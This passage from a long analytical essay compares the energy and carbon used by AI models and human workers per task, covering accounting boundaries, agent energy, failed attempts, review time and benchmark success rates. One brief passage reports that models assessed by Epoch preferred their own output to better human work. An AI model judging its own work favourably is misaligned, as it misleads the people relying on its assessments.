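Applying the 440 grams to a 500-word page gives about 730 grams for the writer, compared with 15 grams for Llama-3-70B. The human-to-AI ratio is then about 49, close to the 53 that Ren and colleagues reported for a US writer. They counted only carbon emissions from electricity generation, which happen to be about as large as those from commuting, office and equipment. Accepting Pauliuk's main objection therefore cuts the hourly figure used by Tomlinson and colleagues by about three-quarters but barely changes the later carbon ratio from Ren and colleagues. A writer who works at home would have a lower footprint, and so a lower ratio.

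In the invoice study, the staffing estimate is a bigger problem than the footprint per worker. The study assumes 23 workers for the manual system and 7 with AI, but its own working times imply far fewer. Handling an invoice manually takes 120 seconds, or about 15 grams of CO2e. With AI, a person spends 45 seconds on each of the 15 percent of invoices that need review, which averages 0.8 grams per invoice, and the AI adds about 0.45 grams. On these figures, manual emissions would be about 11 times those with AI, compared with 3.3 times in the study. Adding back the three supervisory staff in the manual system and the two people who look after the AI system lowers the ratio to about 2.3. AI has lower emissions in each case, but how much lower depends heavily on staff who may never handle an invoice.

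In the AI system with human review, the AI itself accounts for 1 percent of the energy used but 18 percent of the water, because the study assumes that each query uses 34 millilitres.

The 2025 study by Gosmar and colleagues counts less for the worker. Two of its three authors also wrote the invoice study, and it concerns the same Italian software company, Tesisquare, but it assigns each worker little more than a laptop. It estimates the resources needed to process 5,000 supply-chain documents a day:

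| | Manual | AI with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per document | 5–30 min | 0.5–2 min |
| Operators | 70–400 | 7–28 |
| Energy per day | 36.3–194.7 kWh | 6.1–16.2 kWh |

They report that AI reduces energy use by 70 to 90 percent. Like Cheung and colleagues, they leave out the worker's home, food and travel, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Compared with Cheung and colleagues, they assume that the laptop draws fifteen times as much power and that the AI uses about a twentieth as much energy per request.

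A worked example later in the same paper would reverse this result, but its energy rate is much less plausible than the one used in another of the paper's calculations. The example assumes 30 Wh per 1,000 tokens, so extracting data from one eight-page invoice takes 0.357 kWh. Processing 5,000 such documents would then take nearly 1,800 kWh a day, at least nine times as much as the manual process. The other calculation uses 0.24 Wh per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the invoice takes about 2.9 Wh, which is also Bahi's central value for a chat over a document of about 10,000 tokens. If every document were as long as this invoice, the AI-assisted process would then use about 18 to 28 kWh a day, saving roughly 50 to 86 percent.

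The paper's water figures are less useful, because Gosmar and colleagues apply a data centre's rate of cooling water to laptops in an office.

### People as a production cost

Some critics object to the comparison itself, whatever is counted for the worker. This objection followed Sam Altman's remark in February 2026 that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, responded that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Banerjee and Hamza argue that accepting the comparison means judging a living person and a server rack by the same standard, efficiency, so that a person who answers more slowly than a machine looks like an inferior version of it.

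Another form of the objection is that it is an accounting mistake to count the 20 years of food Altman mentioned as a cost of a worker's output. A company spends electricity on training a model only because it expects people to use or buy the output. Parents don't raise a child to obtain 500-word pages, and the child would need food and a warm home even if no employer ever hired them. Economists treat household consumption as the purpose of production, so on this view the food is part of what an economy is for.

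Counting all the energy a writer uses in daily life toward their writing also has the strange result that any improvement in living standards that uses energy makes the writer less efficient, even if it makes no difference to the writing. A page by an Indian writer appears to use less than a tenth of the energy of an American's, mainly because the average Indian household uses so little electricity. If that household bought a refrigerator, its writer would count as less efficient.

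If the objection is right, it also undermines Altman's proposal to leave out training on both sides. A company trains a model to provide the service, so the resources used in training should count toward the AI's total. Since a person's upbringing isn't undertaken for that purpose, leaving out both omits resources that should be counted for the AI but none that should be counted for the person.

Measuring what people use doesn't imply that they exist to be efficient. Employers already record wages and hours without claiming that these measure a person's worth. Ren and colleagues wanted a broader account partly to make companies acknowledge the resources behind the labour they buy. Researchers can also count human energy without assigning it to anyone's job. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) adds 2.9 kWh a day for each person's bodily needs to a country's energy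 use. It includes people of every age, whether or not they work, because the aim is to measure the energy used by society as a whole.

That answer justifies measuring human resource use, but it doesn't justify attributing the resources used in a worker's home or childhood to the page. The objection still allows counting the office, the commute and the computer, which people use to do the job. Even on that narrower count, Llama-3-70B emits about a fiftieth as much carbon per page as the writer, if its first draft is good enough to use.

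## How much of a person's life to charge to an hour of work

Published ratios differ in how much energy they count for both the AI and the person. The table below keeps the AI's energy use fixed and changes only what counts as the writer's. The AI is Llama-3-70B, which Ren and colleagues estimate uses 0.0195 kWh for a 500-word page. The writer takes 1.67 hours, and each energy figure for the writer is the power multiplied by that time.

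| What counts for the writer | Power | Energy per page | Human-to-AI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient laptop | 4 W | 0.007 kWh | 0.35 |
| Brain | 20 W | 0.033 kWh | 1.7 |
| Typical laptop | 75 W | 0.125 kWh | 6.4 |
| Whole body, seated | 100 W | 0.167 kWh | 8.5 |
| US household electricity, spread over every hour | 507 W | 0.85 kWh | 44 |
| All US primary energy per head, spread over every hour | 10,070 W | 16.8 kWh | 860 |
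| Full personal budget, working hours only | 28,000 W | 47 kWh | 2,400 |

The household row is 4,437 kWh a year divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, and the primary energy row is 88,200 kWh divided by the same number. The last row is the 6,666-watt personal budget in the preprint *Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference* multiplied by 168/40, the ratio of hours in a week to hours worked.

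Readers can check the ratio in any row by dividing the writer's power by 11.7 watts, which is the AI's 0.0195 kWh spread over the writer's 1.67 hours. AI uses less energy under any boundary that gives the writer more than about 12 watts. Adding an 8-watt desk lamp to the efficient laptop brings the writer's energy use level with the AI's.

The brain and body get their energy from food, while the energy in the last two rows comes mostly from fuel. Counting the AI's electricity as the fuel needed to generate it, assuming 40 percent of the fuel's energy becomes electricity, lowers the last two ratios to about 345 and 960. The highest ratio is still more than 2,000 times the lowest, although the same model writes the same page in each case.

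### The laptop, the brain and the body

The two laptop figures differ by a factor of nearly 19. Cheung and colleagues based theirs on 3.59 watts reported by Asus and 4.62 watts reported by Dell, while Tomlinson and colleagues took 75 watts as typical. This is the easiest disagreement in the table to settle, since anyone with a plug-in meter can measure what a particular laptop draws. Both figures leave out the person writing the page, so some comparisons start with the power used by the brain.

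The usual figure for the brain's power use is 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 watts. Calculating from oxygen use gives a slightly lower figure. According to *Synapses*, an average adult at rest consumes 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, of which the brain takes about 49. Each millilitre releases roughly 20 joules, so the brain uses about 16 watts and the whole body 84. At 16 watts, the ratio for the brain would be 1.4.

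The writing itself uses very little of this energy. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that goal-directed thinking takes about 5 percent more energy than the brain uses at rest. An earlier review, *The restless brain*, also found that the increase is often below 5 percent. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) explains that most of the brain's energy goes to maintaining its cells and regulating the body, which continues after the writer stops working.

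Five percent of the brain's 20 watts is 1 watt. At that rate, thinking through a page takes 1.7 Wh more than sitting idle for the same time, and the AI uses about 12 times that amount. The 20-watt row therefore overstates the extra energy that writing takes, but it also leaves out most of the body that the writer needs to do the work.

The brain stores almost no energy and depends on a constant supply of glucose and oxygen from the blood. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the brain receives 16 percent of the blood the heart pumps. A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within about 15 seconds, and brain cells begin to die after four to seven minutes. Writing a page therefore requires the lungs, heart, gut and liver as much as the brain.

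Counting only the brain is like counting only a server's processors. The AI figure from Ren and colleagues includes about 0.010 kWh for the processors, and the rest goes to other server parts and to running the data centre. The brain uses 3.3 times as much energy as the processors, and the whole body uses 8.5 times as much as the whole installation. The table compares the brain with the whole installation, which lowers the ratio to 1.7 and makes the person look more efficient than either like-for-like comparison does.

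Measurements of seated adults support the figure of 100 watts for the body. *An Under-the-Table Leg-Movement Apparatus and Changes in Energy Expenditure* reports that 26 people sitting in a standard office chair used an average of 81 kilocalories an hour, or 94 watts. In *Prolonged standing reduces fasting plasma triglyceride but does not influence postprandial metabolism*, the seated average was 2,118 kilocalories a day, or 103 watts.

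Dornfeld (2011) points out in *Considering the energy of labor* that metabolism is still a lower bound on the energy a worker needs, because it omits the losses between farm and stomach. The personal budget in the preprint includes 1,200 watts for growing, processing and delivering one person's food, about twelve times what the seated body uses. Counting the food system instead of the body would raise the energy for a page from 0.167 to 2 kWh, more than twice the household electricity.

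### Nights, children and retirement

An estimate that covers more than the energy a worker's body uses needs a rule for dividing a year's energy use among the hours of work. Dividing by all 8,760 hours in the year assigns an hour of writing the same energy as an hour of sleep. Dividing by 2,080 working hours (40 a week for 52 weeks) makes the figure for each hour of work 4.2 times as large.

Rocco (2016), in *Accounting for human labour in LCA*, gives the 8,760-hour rule a formal basis. He treats household consumption as serving two purposes, work and leisure, and divides it by time:

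consumption charged to work = total household consumption × hours worked / hours lived by the whole population

One method assigns each hour of work the average amount a person consumes per hour of life, which is how Ren and colleagues and Tomlinson and colleagues calculate their human figures. It does not assign to work what children and retired people consume, or what workers consume outside working hours. It also counts unpaid cooking and child care as leisure, although much of that work makes paid work possible.

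Dornfeld charges more to the worker. He argues that a worker must have a childhood and an old age, just as a factory must build a machine tool and eventually scrap it. Dornfeld therefore divides a country's energy among its workers instead of its residents, but still over every hour of the year. This uses today's children and pensioners to stand in for the worker's own early and late life. (The energy that went into the worker's past education is a separate question, closer to the training of a model.)

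Some older studies charge even more of a person's life to their work. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, modelled households and government as sectors inside the economy, so that household purchases became inputs to production, like a steel mill's coal. Giampietro, Bukkens and Pimentel (1993), in *Labor Productivity*, found that published values for one hour of labour ran from hundreds of kilocalories to over 100,000, depending on what was counted. At 100,000 kilocalories (116 kWh) an hour, the page would take 194 kWh and the ratio would be about 9,900.

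The next table applies four rules to the same 88,200 kWh per US resident. It assumes, for simplicity, that half of all residents have a full-time job. The last column gives the share of the country's energy that each rule would assign to paid work if analysts applied it to every worker.

| Who carries the energy | Hours that carry it | Energy per page | Ratio | Share of national energy charged to paid work |
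|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident | All 8,760 | 17 kWh | 860 | 12% |
| Workers only | All 8,760 | 34 kWh | 1,700 | 24% |
| Every resident | 2,080 at work | 71 kWh | 3,600 | 50% |
| Workers only | 2,080 at work | 141 kWh | 7,200 | 100% |

The third row includes all of a worker's own consumption, including on nights and weekends, but nobody else's. The preprint uses the same rule with a smaller energy budget.

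The best argument for the 2,080-hour rule is that people keep using resources when they aren't working. Giampietro and colleagues estimate that almost 80 percent of the metabolic energy a population uses goes on activities other than work, whereas almost 80 percent of the energy behind a tractor's power is the fuel it burns while running. By their figures, a person tilling a hectare applies 107 MJ of muscle power and a small tractor applies 403 MJ, so the person appears to use about a quarter as much energy. Once they include the energy needed to supply that power, the person needs 10,700 MJ and the tractor 3,100 MJ. The AI comparison reverses in the same way between the first and last rows of the first table.

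But the 2,080-hour rule has some odd results. If a writer goes from 40 hours a week to 20 and otherwise lives the same way, the energy charged to each page doubles, from 47 to 93 kWh in the preprint's budget. A 60-hour week would cut the 47 kWh by a third. And if all the country's energy is divided among paid hours, a retired volunteer who writes the same page is charged none. The 8,760-hour rule gives the same figure whether the writer is an employee or a volunteer, and whether they work full-time or part-time.

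The rule also assigns little or no energy to life outside work. Giampietro and colleagues don't accept that view of an economy, even though they count the energy of non-working hours when they assess human power. "Sustaining human activity is a value in itself," they write, and they think leisure produces economic value too. If evenings and weekends have a value of their own, some of the energy should be assigned to them. Dividing by all hours is the simpler way to do that, though there is no physical reason to give an hour of writing and an hour of sleep the same share of a household's electricity.

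Charging a worker's everyday energy use to labour can also count the same energy twice. National primary energy includes what factories use, and an account of a manufactured product already covers its factory. Dornfeld therefore subtracts industrial energy before dividing. In *Energy Use per Worker-Hour*, Zhang and Dornfeld estimate 30 MJ, or 8.3 kWh, for an hour of US industrial labour, which would give the page a ratio of about 710. The 30 MJ figure looks too low for a rule that divides by workers alone. Dornfeld cites an earlier estimate of 40 MJ an hour for every US resident. If half of residents work, that is 80 MJ per worker, and subtracting industrial energy would reduce it to 30 MJ only if industry used more than 60 percent of the country's energy. Industry's share is nearer a third, so the published figure fits a division by the whole population better.

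For office work, the equivalent correction would remove energy used in offices and data centres if the account lists them separately. Rocco avoids the problem by moving consumption out of the household account when he charges it to work. In his model of the Italian economy in 2010, total energy use stays at 90,892 thousand tonnes of oil equivalent with or without labour, but its distribution changes. Including labour raises the energy attributed to each euro of manufactured goods by 1 percent and to each euro of education by 30.5 percent. The treatment of labour can make little difference to a comparison of two factories, but it determines almost the whole result when the product is a page of text.

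### The same page written in India

Ren and colleagues assign an Indian writer 349 kWh of household electricity a year, an average of 40 watts, so their ratio for the page falls from 44 to 3.4.

The difference between countries depends on what is counted. It is small if only the laptop and the writer's body are included, because the same laptop draws the same power in India and the US, and seated people of the same size use about the same energy. With household electricity, the US writer's figure is 12.7 times the Indian writer's. With all the electricity a country uses, including in offices and factories, it is about 9 times, based on Ren and colleagues' figure of 1,395 kWh per head for India and Baquero's of about 12,500 for the US. The Indian writer's figure would then be about 14 times the AI's, and the US writer's about 122 times. For total carbon emissions, Tomlinson and colleagues'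 national averages put the US figure at about 8 times the Indian one.

Some of the household gap also comes from counting only electricity, which leaves out the bottled gas or firewood that many Indian homes cook with. The average also includes households that can afford very little power, and someone who writes on a computer for a living probably uses more than the average. For both reasons, 3.4 is probably too low for the people AI would compete with.

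A household's footprint may be low because it goes without. Giampietro and colleagues put energy use at about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in the United States and about 10,000 in pre-industrial societies. They use "spare power" to mean the energy left over after running the energy supply itself, and assume that it rises with the standard of living. Its uses include education, health care, culture and recreation. In the time it takes to write a page, a pre-industrial resident would use 0.8 kWh, slightly less than a US resident's household electricity alone over the same period. This lower figure would not mean that pre-industrial life was a more efficient way of producing text.

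Efficiency means getting the same service from less energy. A US family that insulates its house and stays just as warm has become more efficient, while a family that turns off the heating because it can't pay the bill has not. If the two families save the same amount of energy, a writer's footprint falls by the same amount in either home. A ratio built on national averages can't separate the two cases, so India's 3.4 is fairly good evidence that many Indians have little electricity, but weak evidence that Indian writers are efficient. To compare methods of writing with wealth held constant, an analyst could assign both writers the same standard of living and vary only the workplace, equipment and power supply.

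### Matching the boundary to the question

A firm that wants to know how much electricity its writers use on the job should meter the laptop and the lamp and add a share of the office's electricity. Neither household averages nor the brain's energy use measures this. The AI's figure is equivalent to less than 12 watts, so even modest office lighting and heating will usually put the person above it.

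The brain and body figures suit a comparison of biological and electronic computing. The brain should be compared with the processors, and the body with the complete installation. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the largest supercomputer, which draws over a million times as much. This compares power, though, and a machine that draws a lot of power can still use little energy per page if it finishes quickly or serves many users at once.

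The most consistent way to estimate how much of a country's present energy use accompanies an hour of work is to spread the per-resident figure over every hour. This treats paid and unpaid time alike and, with Rocco's adjustment, avoids counting consumption twice. For a US writer, the result is 44 for household electricity alone, or about 345 for all primary energy with both sides measured as fuel.

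Charging everything to working hours addresses the broader question of what it takes to sustain a workforce, including its children and old people. The 2,400 in the first table is a poor estimate of this because it charges one adult's flights and weekends to the page but omits that adult's dependants and the households of the people whose work the AI depends on.

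## The energy AI uses to finish a task to the required standard

Ren and colleagues' figure of 19.5 Wh (0.0195 kWh) per page is for a 2024 model that gets the page right on its first attempt. A chatbot now answers a typical question with about an eightieth of that energy, while a coding agent can use forty times as much on one task. Neither figure accounts for failed attempts or the time people spend checking the result.

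### A typical query

Google puts the energy use of a median text prompt at 0.24 Wh, and OpenAI puts that of an average query at 0.34 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, gives a similar median of 0.31 Wh per query for the largest models, with an interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. It also concludes that some prominent public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume conditions unlike those of a large commercial service.

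One of those conditions is how many requests a server handles at once. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of a server with two Nvidia chips at different request rates. When they increased the rate from one request a second to sixteen, power draw rose from 1,185 to 1,375 watts and output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, so the energy per token fell by more than two-thirds.

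Measured energy also depends on which parts of the server are metered. In the same tests, metering only the graphics chips missed 41 to 45 percent of the server's energy.

The energy a query uses also depends on its length and the model that answers it. *How Hungry Is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimates that a short GPT-4o query uses 0.42 Wh, while a long prompt to the most energy-intensive models uses over 29 Wh, about 70 times as much.

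A median hides this spread, and Google calculates its median in an unusual way. Couch (2026) explains in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that Google finds the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that serves the prompt in the middle of the ranking. The result describes one model's average prompt and leaves out the models that use more energy per prompt.

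Anyone adding up the energy of many queries needs the mean per query. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) estimates it with a model. The model multiplies the number of input and output tokens by the time each takes on typical hardware and by the hardware's power, then adds data-centre overhead and spare capacity. Its median request uses 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' figures, but its mean is 0.797 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests uses 57.8 percent of the electricity. General chat averages 0.26 Wh per request, and "deep problem solving" averages 5.5 Wh.

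Garland and Heneghan estimate that students and staff at a university with 20,000 students send about 17 million messages to AI a year. Multiplying that number by the median energy per message gives 5.1 MWh, while the full model gives 17.3 MWh, or 3.4 times as much. The difference comes from heavier requests and from software that turns one message into several calls to the AI model.

These figures are modelled, and the estimate for the university ranges from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. The exact ratio of mean to median depends on an assumed mix of tasks. The hardware side of the model is better supported, since its estimates of processing speed were within a factor of two of the measured speed in 12 of 13 test cases that Garland and Heneghan had set aside.

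### Agents that run for minutes or hours

An agent repeatedly calls a model, runs a command or opens a file, and adds the result to its working text. Each call must take in everything that came before, so later steps tend to use more energy. Runs can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports runs of about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

Couch, who works in software, estimated his use of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code from its logs. His median session contained 5 messages from him and 19 replies from tools, and it processed 592,000 tokens. To convert tokens to energy, he started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a GPT-4o query with 100,000 tokens of input uses 40 Wh. He assumed that, compared with input tokens, output tokens take five times as much energy and text the model has already processed takes a tenth as much, because Anthropic prices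 them in those proportions.

This gave 41 Wh for a median session and 1,300 Wh for a median working day, in which Couch runs two or three agents at a time for a few hours. The day uses as much energy as about 32 median sessions, so long sessions probably account for much of the total. Couch calls the method "napkin math" and deliberately erred on the high side by using the conversion for very long inputs. His conversion for medium-length inputs would halve both results.

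The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives higher figures for another heavy user, the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather. Over eight weeks in 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off about 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 percent of those tokens were earlier text that the agents processed again. He estimates that this work used 170 kWh of energy (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day.

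The two estimates work out to 69 and 53 Wh per million tokens, so nearly all the difference between them comes from how much each person used the agents. But their agreement on energy per token is weak evidence that either is right, because both assume, based on prices, that rereading a token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a new one.

Luo and colleagues ran an agent using a 27-billion-parameter model on 50 software repair tasks, one at a time, and metered the whole server. The average task used 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kWh), equivalent to about 35 minutes at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts. While the agent waited for a command or a test to finish, the chips' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the rest of the server kept drawing power.

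| AI use | Energy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Measured by Google |
| Couch's median session | 41 Wh | Token logs and an assumed rate |
| Hausfather's average prompt | 150 Wh | Token logs and assumed rates |
| Software repair task, Luo and colleagues | 830 Wh | Whole server metered |
| Couch's median day | 1,300 Wh | Token logs and an assumed rate |
| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 Wh | Token logs and assumed rates |

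The metered figure of 830 Wh is high partly because the server was running nothing else. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server used when busy with short conversations. At the busy server's rate, the roughly 51,000 output tokens in a repair task would take only 13 Wh. A real service would use more than that, because this estimate leaves out the tools and much of the rereading, but a commercial provider could use far less than 830 Wh by running many agents on the same equipment.

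### 220 office tasks on a meter

*Joules-to-GDP* covers both AI and human work, whereas a software repair task has no recorded human time for comparison. Its researchers, most of them at Stanford University, took 220 tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic assignments that OpenAI published in 2025. The tasks include five from each of 44 occupations and ask for finished products such as spreadsheets, reports, presentations and code. For every task, the researchers had an expert's version and a record of how long the expert took.

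Five openly available models did each task as agents, with a terminal and a file editor. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then compared the agent's version with the expert's without knowing which was which. If the agent's version won or tied, the researchers credited it with the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. If it lost, they credited nothing. The main measure is:

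net value per megajoule = (value of wins and ties − cost of all runs) / energy of all runs

The energy figures include the energy used by the graphics chips, main processors and memory. The servers handled 20 tasks at a time, and the researchers divided the energy at each moment equally among the tasks still running. The averages below give more weight to occupations in large sectors of the US economy. The hours saved for the last four models are the published hours saved per megajoule multiplied by each model's energy use.

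| Model | Energy per task | Cost | Value credited | Expert hours saved | Net value per MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 0.430 MJ (0.12 kWh) | $1.92 | $74.19 | 1.64 | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.516 MJ (0.14 kWh) | $4.12 | $67.81 | 1.25 | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.097 MJ (0.03 kWh) | $0.86 | $41.38 | 1.05 | $418 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.137 MJ (0.04 kWh) | $1.98 | $39.73 | 0.87 | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.103 MJ (0.03 kWh) | $1.12 | $35.88 | 0.85 | $336 |

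GLM 5.2 did the most useful work, but Gemma 4 31B delivered 56 percent of GLM 5.2's net value with 23 percent of the energy. GPT-OSS 120B cost almost the same as GLM 5.2 but used 68 percent less energy. Price can therefore be a poor guide to energy use, which is a reason for caution about estimates based on price, such as Couch's.

The ranking depends on the hardware as well as the models. GLM 5.2 ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips and the other four on eight H100s. When the researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single H100, it used 0.159 MJ per task and delivered $64.79 of value. On eight, it used 3.24 times the energy, finished in 22 percent less time and delivered nearly the same value. The single-chip result, $402 per megajoule, moves Qwen3.6-27B from last place to well ahead of GLM 5.2. On a newer B200 chip it reaches $536, ahead of Gemma's result on eight H100s. Gemma was therefore the most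 efficient of the five on the equipment used in the comparison, but may not be on other hardware.

The results for single occupations are weaker still, because each rests on only five tasks. GLM 5.2's very low time saving for supervisors of office staff, for example, is based on one success in five tasks. Among broader groups of occupations, software development gave the most net value per megajoule, and it stayed first in 76.5 percent of trials in which the researchers removed one task at random from each group. Engineering saved the most hours per megajoule but stayed first in only 40.4 percent of those trials.

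GLM 5.2's results are all lower when it is compared with experts who used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. These experts took about 23 percent less time than unaided experts, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often as it matched unaided experts' work. Net value per megajoule fell by 70 percent, from $168 to $50, and hours saved per megajoule fell by 65 percent. More than half of the fall in value came from the higher standard of the work, and the rest came from the shorter working time that the AI replaced. The $50 figure is more relevant to an office whose staff already use chatbots.

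*Joules-to-GDP* leaves out cooling, training, the manufacture of equipment and the time an expert would spend reviewing the output. It also did not measure the energy used by fans or lost in power conversion, which together took 19.5 percent of the energy on Luo and colleagues' server. Adding that share, and the 17 percent that Ren and colleagues allow for data-centre overhead, would raise GLM 5.2's energy use from 0.12 to about 0.17 kWh per task. A busy commercial service, however, would probably share its chips among more than 20 tasks at once, which would lower the energy per task.

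The judge is a larger source of doubt. Human experts reviewed 32 of the comparisons and agreed with the judge on 23, or 72 percent. Two judges who each passed 58 percent of the work at random would agree about half the time. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 85 percent.

### What failed attempts add

Across the 44 occupations, GLM 5.2 won or tied on 128 of 220 tasks, a success rate of 58 percent. Dividing 0.12 kWh by 0.58 gives about 0.21 kWh per accepted task. If the judge was too lenient in every disagreement among the 32 reviewed cases, the success rate would be nearer 30 percent and the energy about 0.40 kWh. If it was too strict in every one, the figures would be 86 percent and 0.14 kWh.

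Energy per call doesn't show how much energy failed attempts add to a task. In an example from *Energy per Successful Goal*, an agent failed twice on a logic problem and solved it on the third attempt. The three attempts used 487 joules over 21 calls, an average of 23 joules per call. Counting only the successful attempt gives 159 joules, about a third of the total. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, also suggests that energy per successful task is a better measure for agents than energy per token, and describes agents' energy use as largely unexplored.

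Counting failures can change which system appears to use less energy. *Energy per Successful Goal* found that ranking models by energy per correct answer instead of energy per question changed which model came first in 6 of 14 cases. The smallest model, TinyLlama, often used the least energy per question but got so many wrong that a model with 30 billion parameters used less per correct answer.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that uses ten times as much energy as a single call can use less energy per correct answer only if the single call fails more than 90 percent of the time. On 50 school mathematics problems, one model solved 48 with single calls and 45 as an agent, and the agent used 4.8 times as much energy per correct answer. Another model solved an exact calculation only 3 times in 30 with single calls. The agent passed the calculation to a calculator and used 4 percent as much energy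 per correct answer.

Retries brought diminishing returns, as they did in Huang's coding runs. *Joules-to-GDP* ran GLM 5.2 four times on every task and gave full credit if any version won or tied. Compared with a single run, this took about four times the energy (1.760 MJ, up from 0.430 MJ) for 26 percent more credited value ($93.42, up from $74.19). It made all four runs even when the first succeeded, so a system that stopped at the first success would use less energy for the same value.

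Stopping at the first success requires someone or something to recognise it. Software tests can do this for some code, but the agents in *Energy per Successful Goal* retried only after an error or a timeout, not after a wrong answer. One model completed all 30 multi-step conversations in a test but passed none of the checks, so its energy per successful task was undefined even though its energy per completed task could be calculated.

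### Twenty minutes of review

Suppose an expert spends 20 minutes checking each of GLM 5.2's outputs. If we assign each hour of the expert's time a US resident's average household electricity use, 0.51 kWh, the check uses 0.17 kWh. That is more than the 0.12 kWh metered for the AI's run, and about the same as the run's total once cooling and other overhead are included. For Gemma 4 31B, the check would use about six times as much energy as the run. For GLM 5.2, the gap is wider in money, since 20 minutes at $30 an hour costs $10 and the run costs $1.92.

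This result depends on how much energy is counted for each hour of the reviewer's time. The review uses more energy than GLM 5.2's metered amount only if the reviewer's time is counted at more than about 360 watts. The reviewer's laptop alone, at 30 watts, would use 0.01 kWh, a twelfth of what the AI uses.

The response to a failed check matters even more. In the next table, an expert redoes each of the 42 percent of tasks that fail. An expert working alone takes 2.34 hours per task, the median for GDPval. If failed tasks take as long as the others, an expert using AI spends 20 minutes per task on review and an average of 59 minutes redoing failures, for a total of 1.31 hours.

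| What an hour of the expert's time carries | Expert alone | AI, review and redoing failures | Human-to-AI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 30 W | 0.07 kWh | 0.16 kWh | 0.44 |
| US household electricity, 507 W | 1.19 kWh | 0.78 kWh | 1.5 |
| Full personal budget, working hours only, 28,000 W | 65.5 kWh | 36.8 kWh | 1.8 |

Attributing more energy to each hour of human time favours AI only up to a limit, because the reviewer's time is counted at the same rate. Even if AI used no energy, the ratio would be 2.34 hours divided by 1.31, or 1.8. The preprint on per-task energy reports a ratio of 31,000, which is possible only because nobody checks or corrects the AI's text. If someone spent two minutes checking a task that takes a person 100 minutes, the ratio could not exceed 50, even if every output passed.

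The example puts AI at a disadvantage by counting review time only for the agent's work. Many firms would also have a second person review the expert's work, and adding the same 20 minutes for that review would raise the limit from 1.8 to about 2. However, the example also favours AI by assuming that the reviewer catches every failure and that an agent's bad draft doesn't slow down the person who has to replace it.

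### How often the output is good enough

The success rate is therefore the most important number on the AI side, and it varies greatly with the task and the standard. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

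At a 2.5 percent acceptance rate, the simple formula gives 40 attempts per accepted project. If each attempt takes 20 minutes to check, a client would spend more than 13 hours reviewing work to get one usable result. At 41.3 percent, the client would need 2.4 attempts and 48 minutes of review. The true numbers are probably higher in both cases, because the hardest projects need the most retries.

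If people redo the failed projects instead, and those projects take as long as the rest, a success rate of 41.3 percent limits the human-to-AI ratio to 1.7, even if checking takes no time and the AI uses no electricity. At 2.5 percent, the limit was 1.03. A year of progress on this test has changed the comparison far more than any plausible improvement in energy per query could. The energy used to get the better results is unknown because Anthropic had published no figures per prompt or per token when Hausfather looked in August 2026.

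Epoch AI applies a stricter standard to its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

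An average mark of 82 percent and a success rate of zero give very different energy figures. If only work of an employee's standard counts, the models produced nothing acceptable even with retries, so the energy per accepted task is undefined. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so a client with that lower standard could have accepted that work. The models also could not be relied on to check themselves, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

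A draft that scores 82 percent may still be useful if an employee can correct it quickly. The saving depends on how long it takes to find and fix the errors. If that takes half as long as doing the whole task, AI can at most halve the human energy used. If the errors are hard to find, as they may be in a research article with a plausible but mistaken analysis, correcting the draft could take longer than starting again, and the AI's energy use would add to the total.

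## Spreading the cost of training and equipment over tasks

Most energy figures for finished tasks count only the energy used to run the model. Adding each task's share of the training energy requires knowing how much energy training used and how many queries the model will answer over its lifetime. Developers rarely publish either number, and the second is usually a guess. Depending on that guess, training can account for most of a query's footprint or almost none of it.

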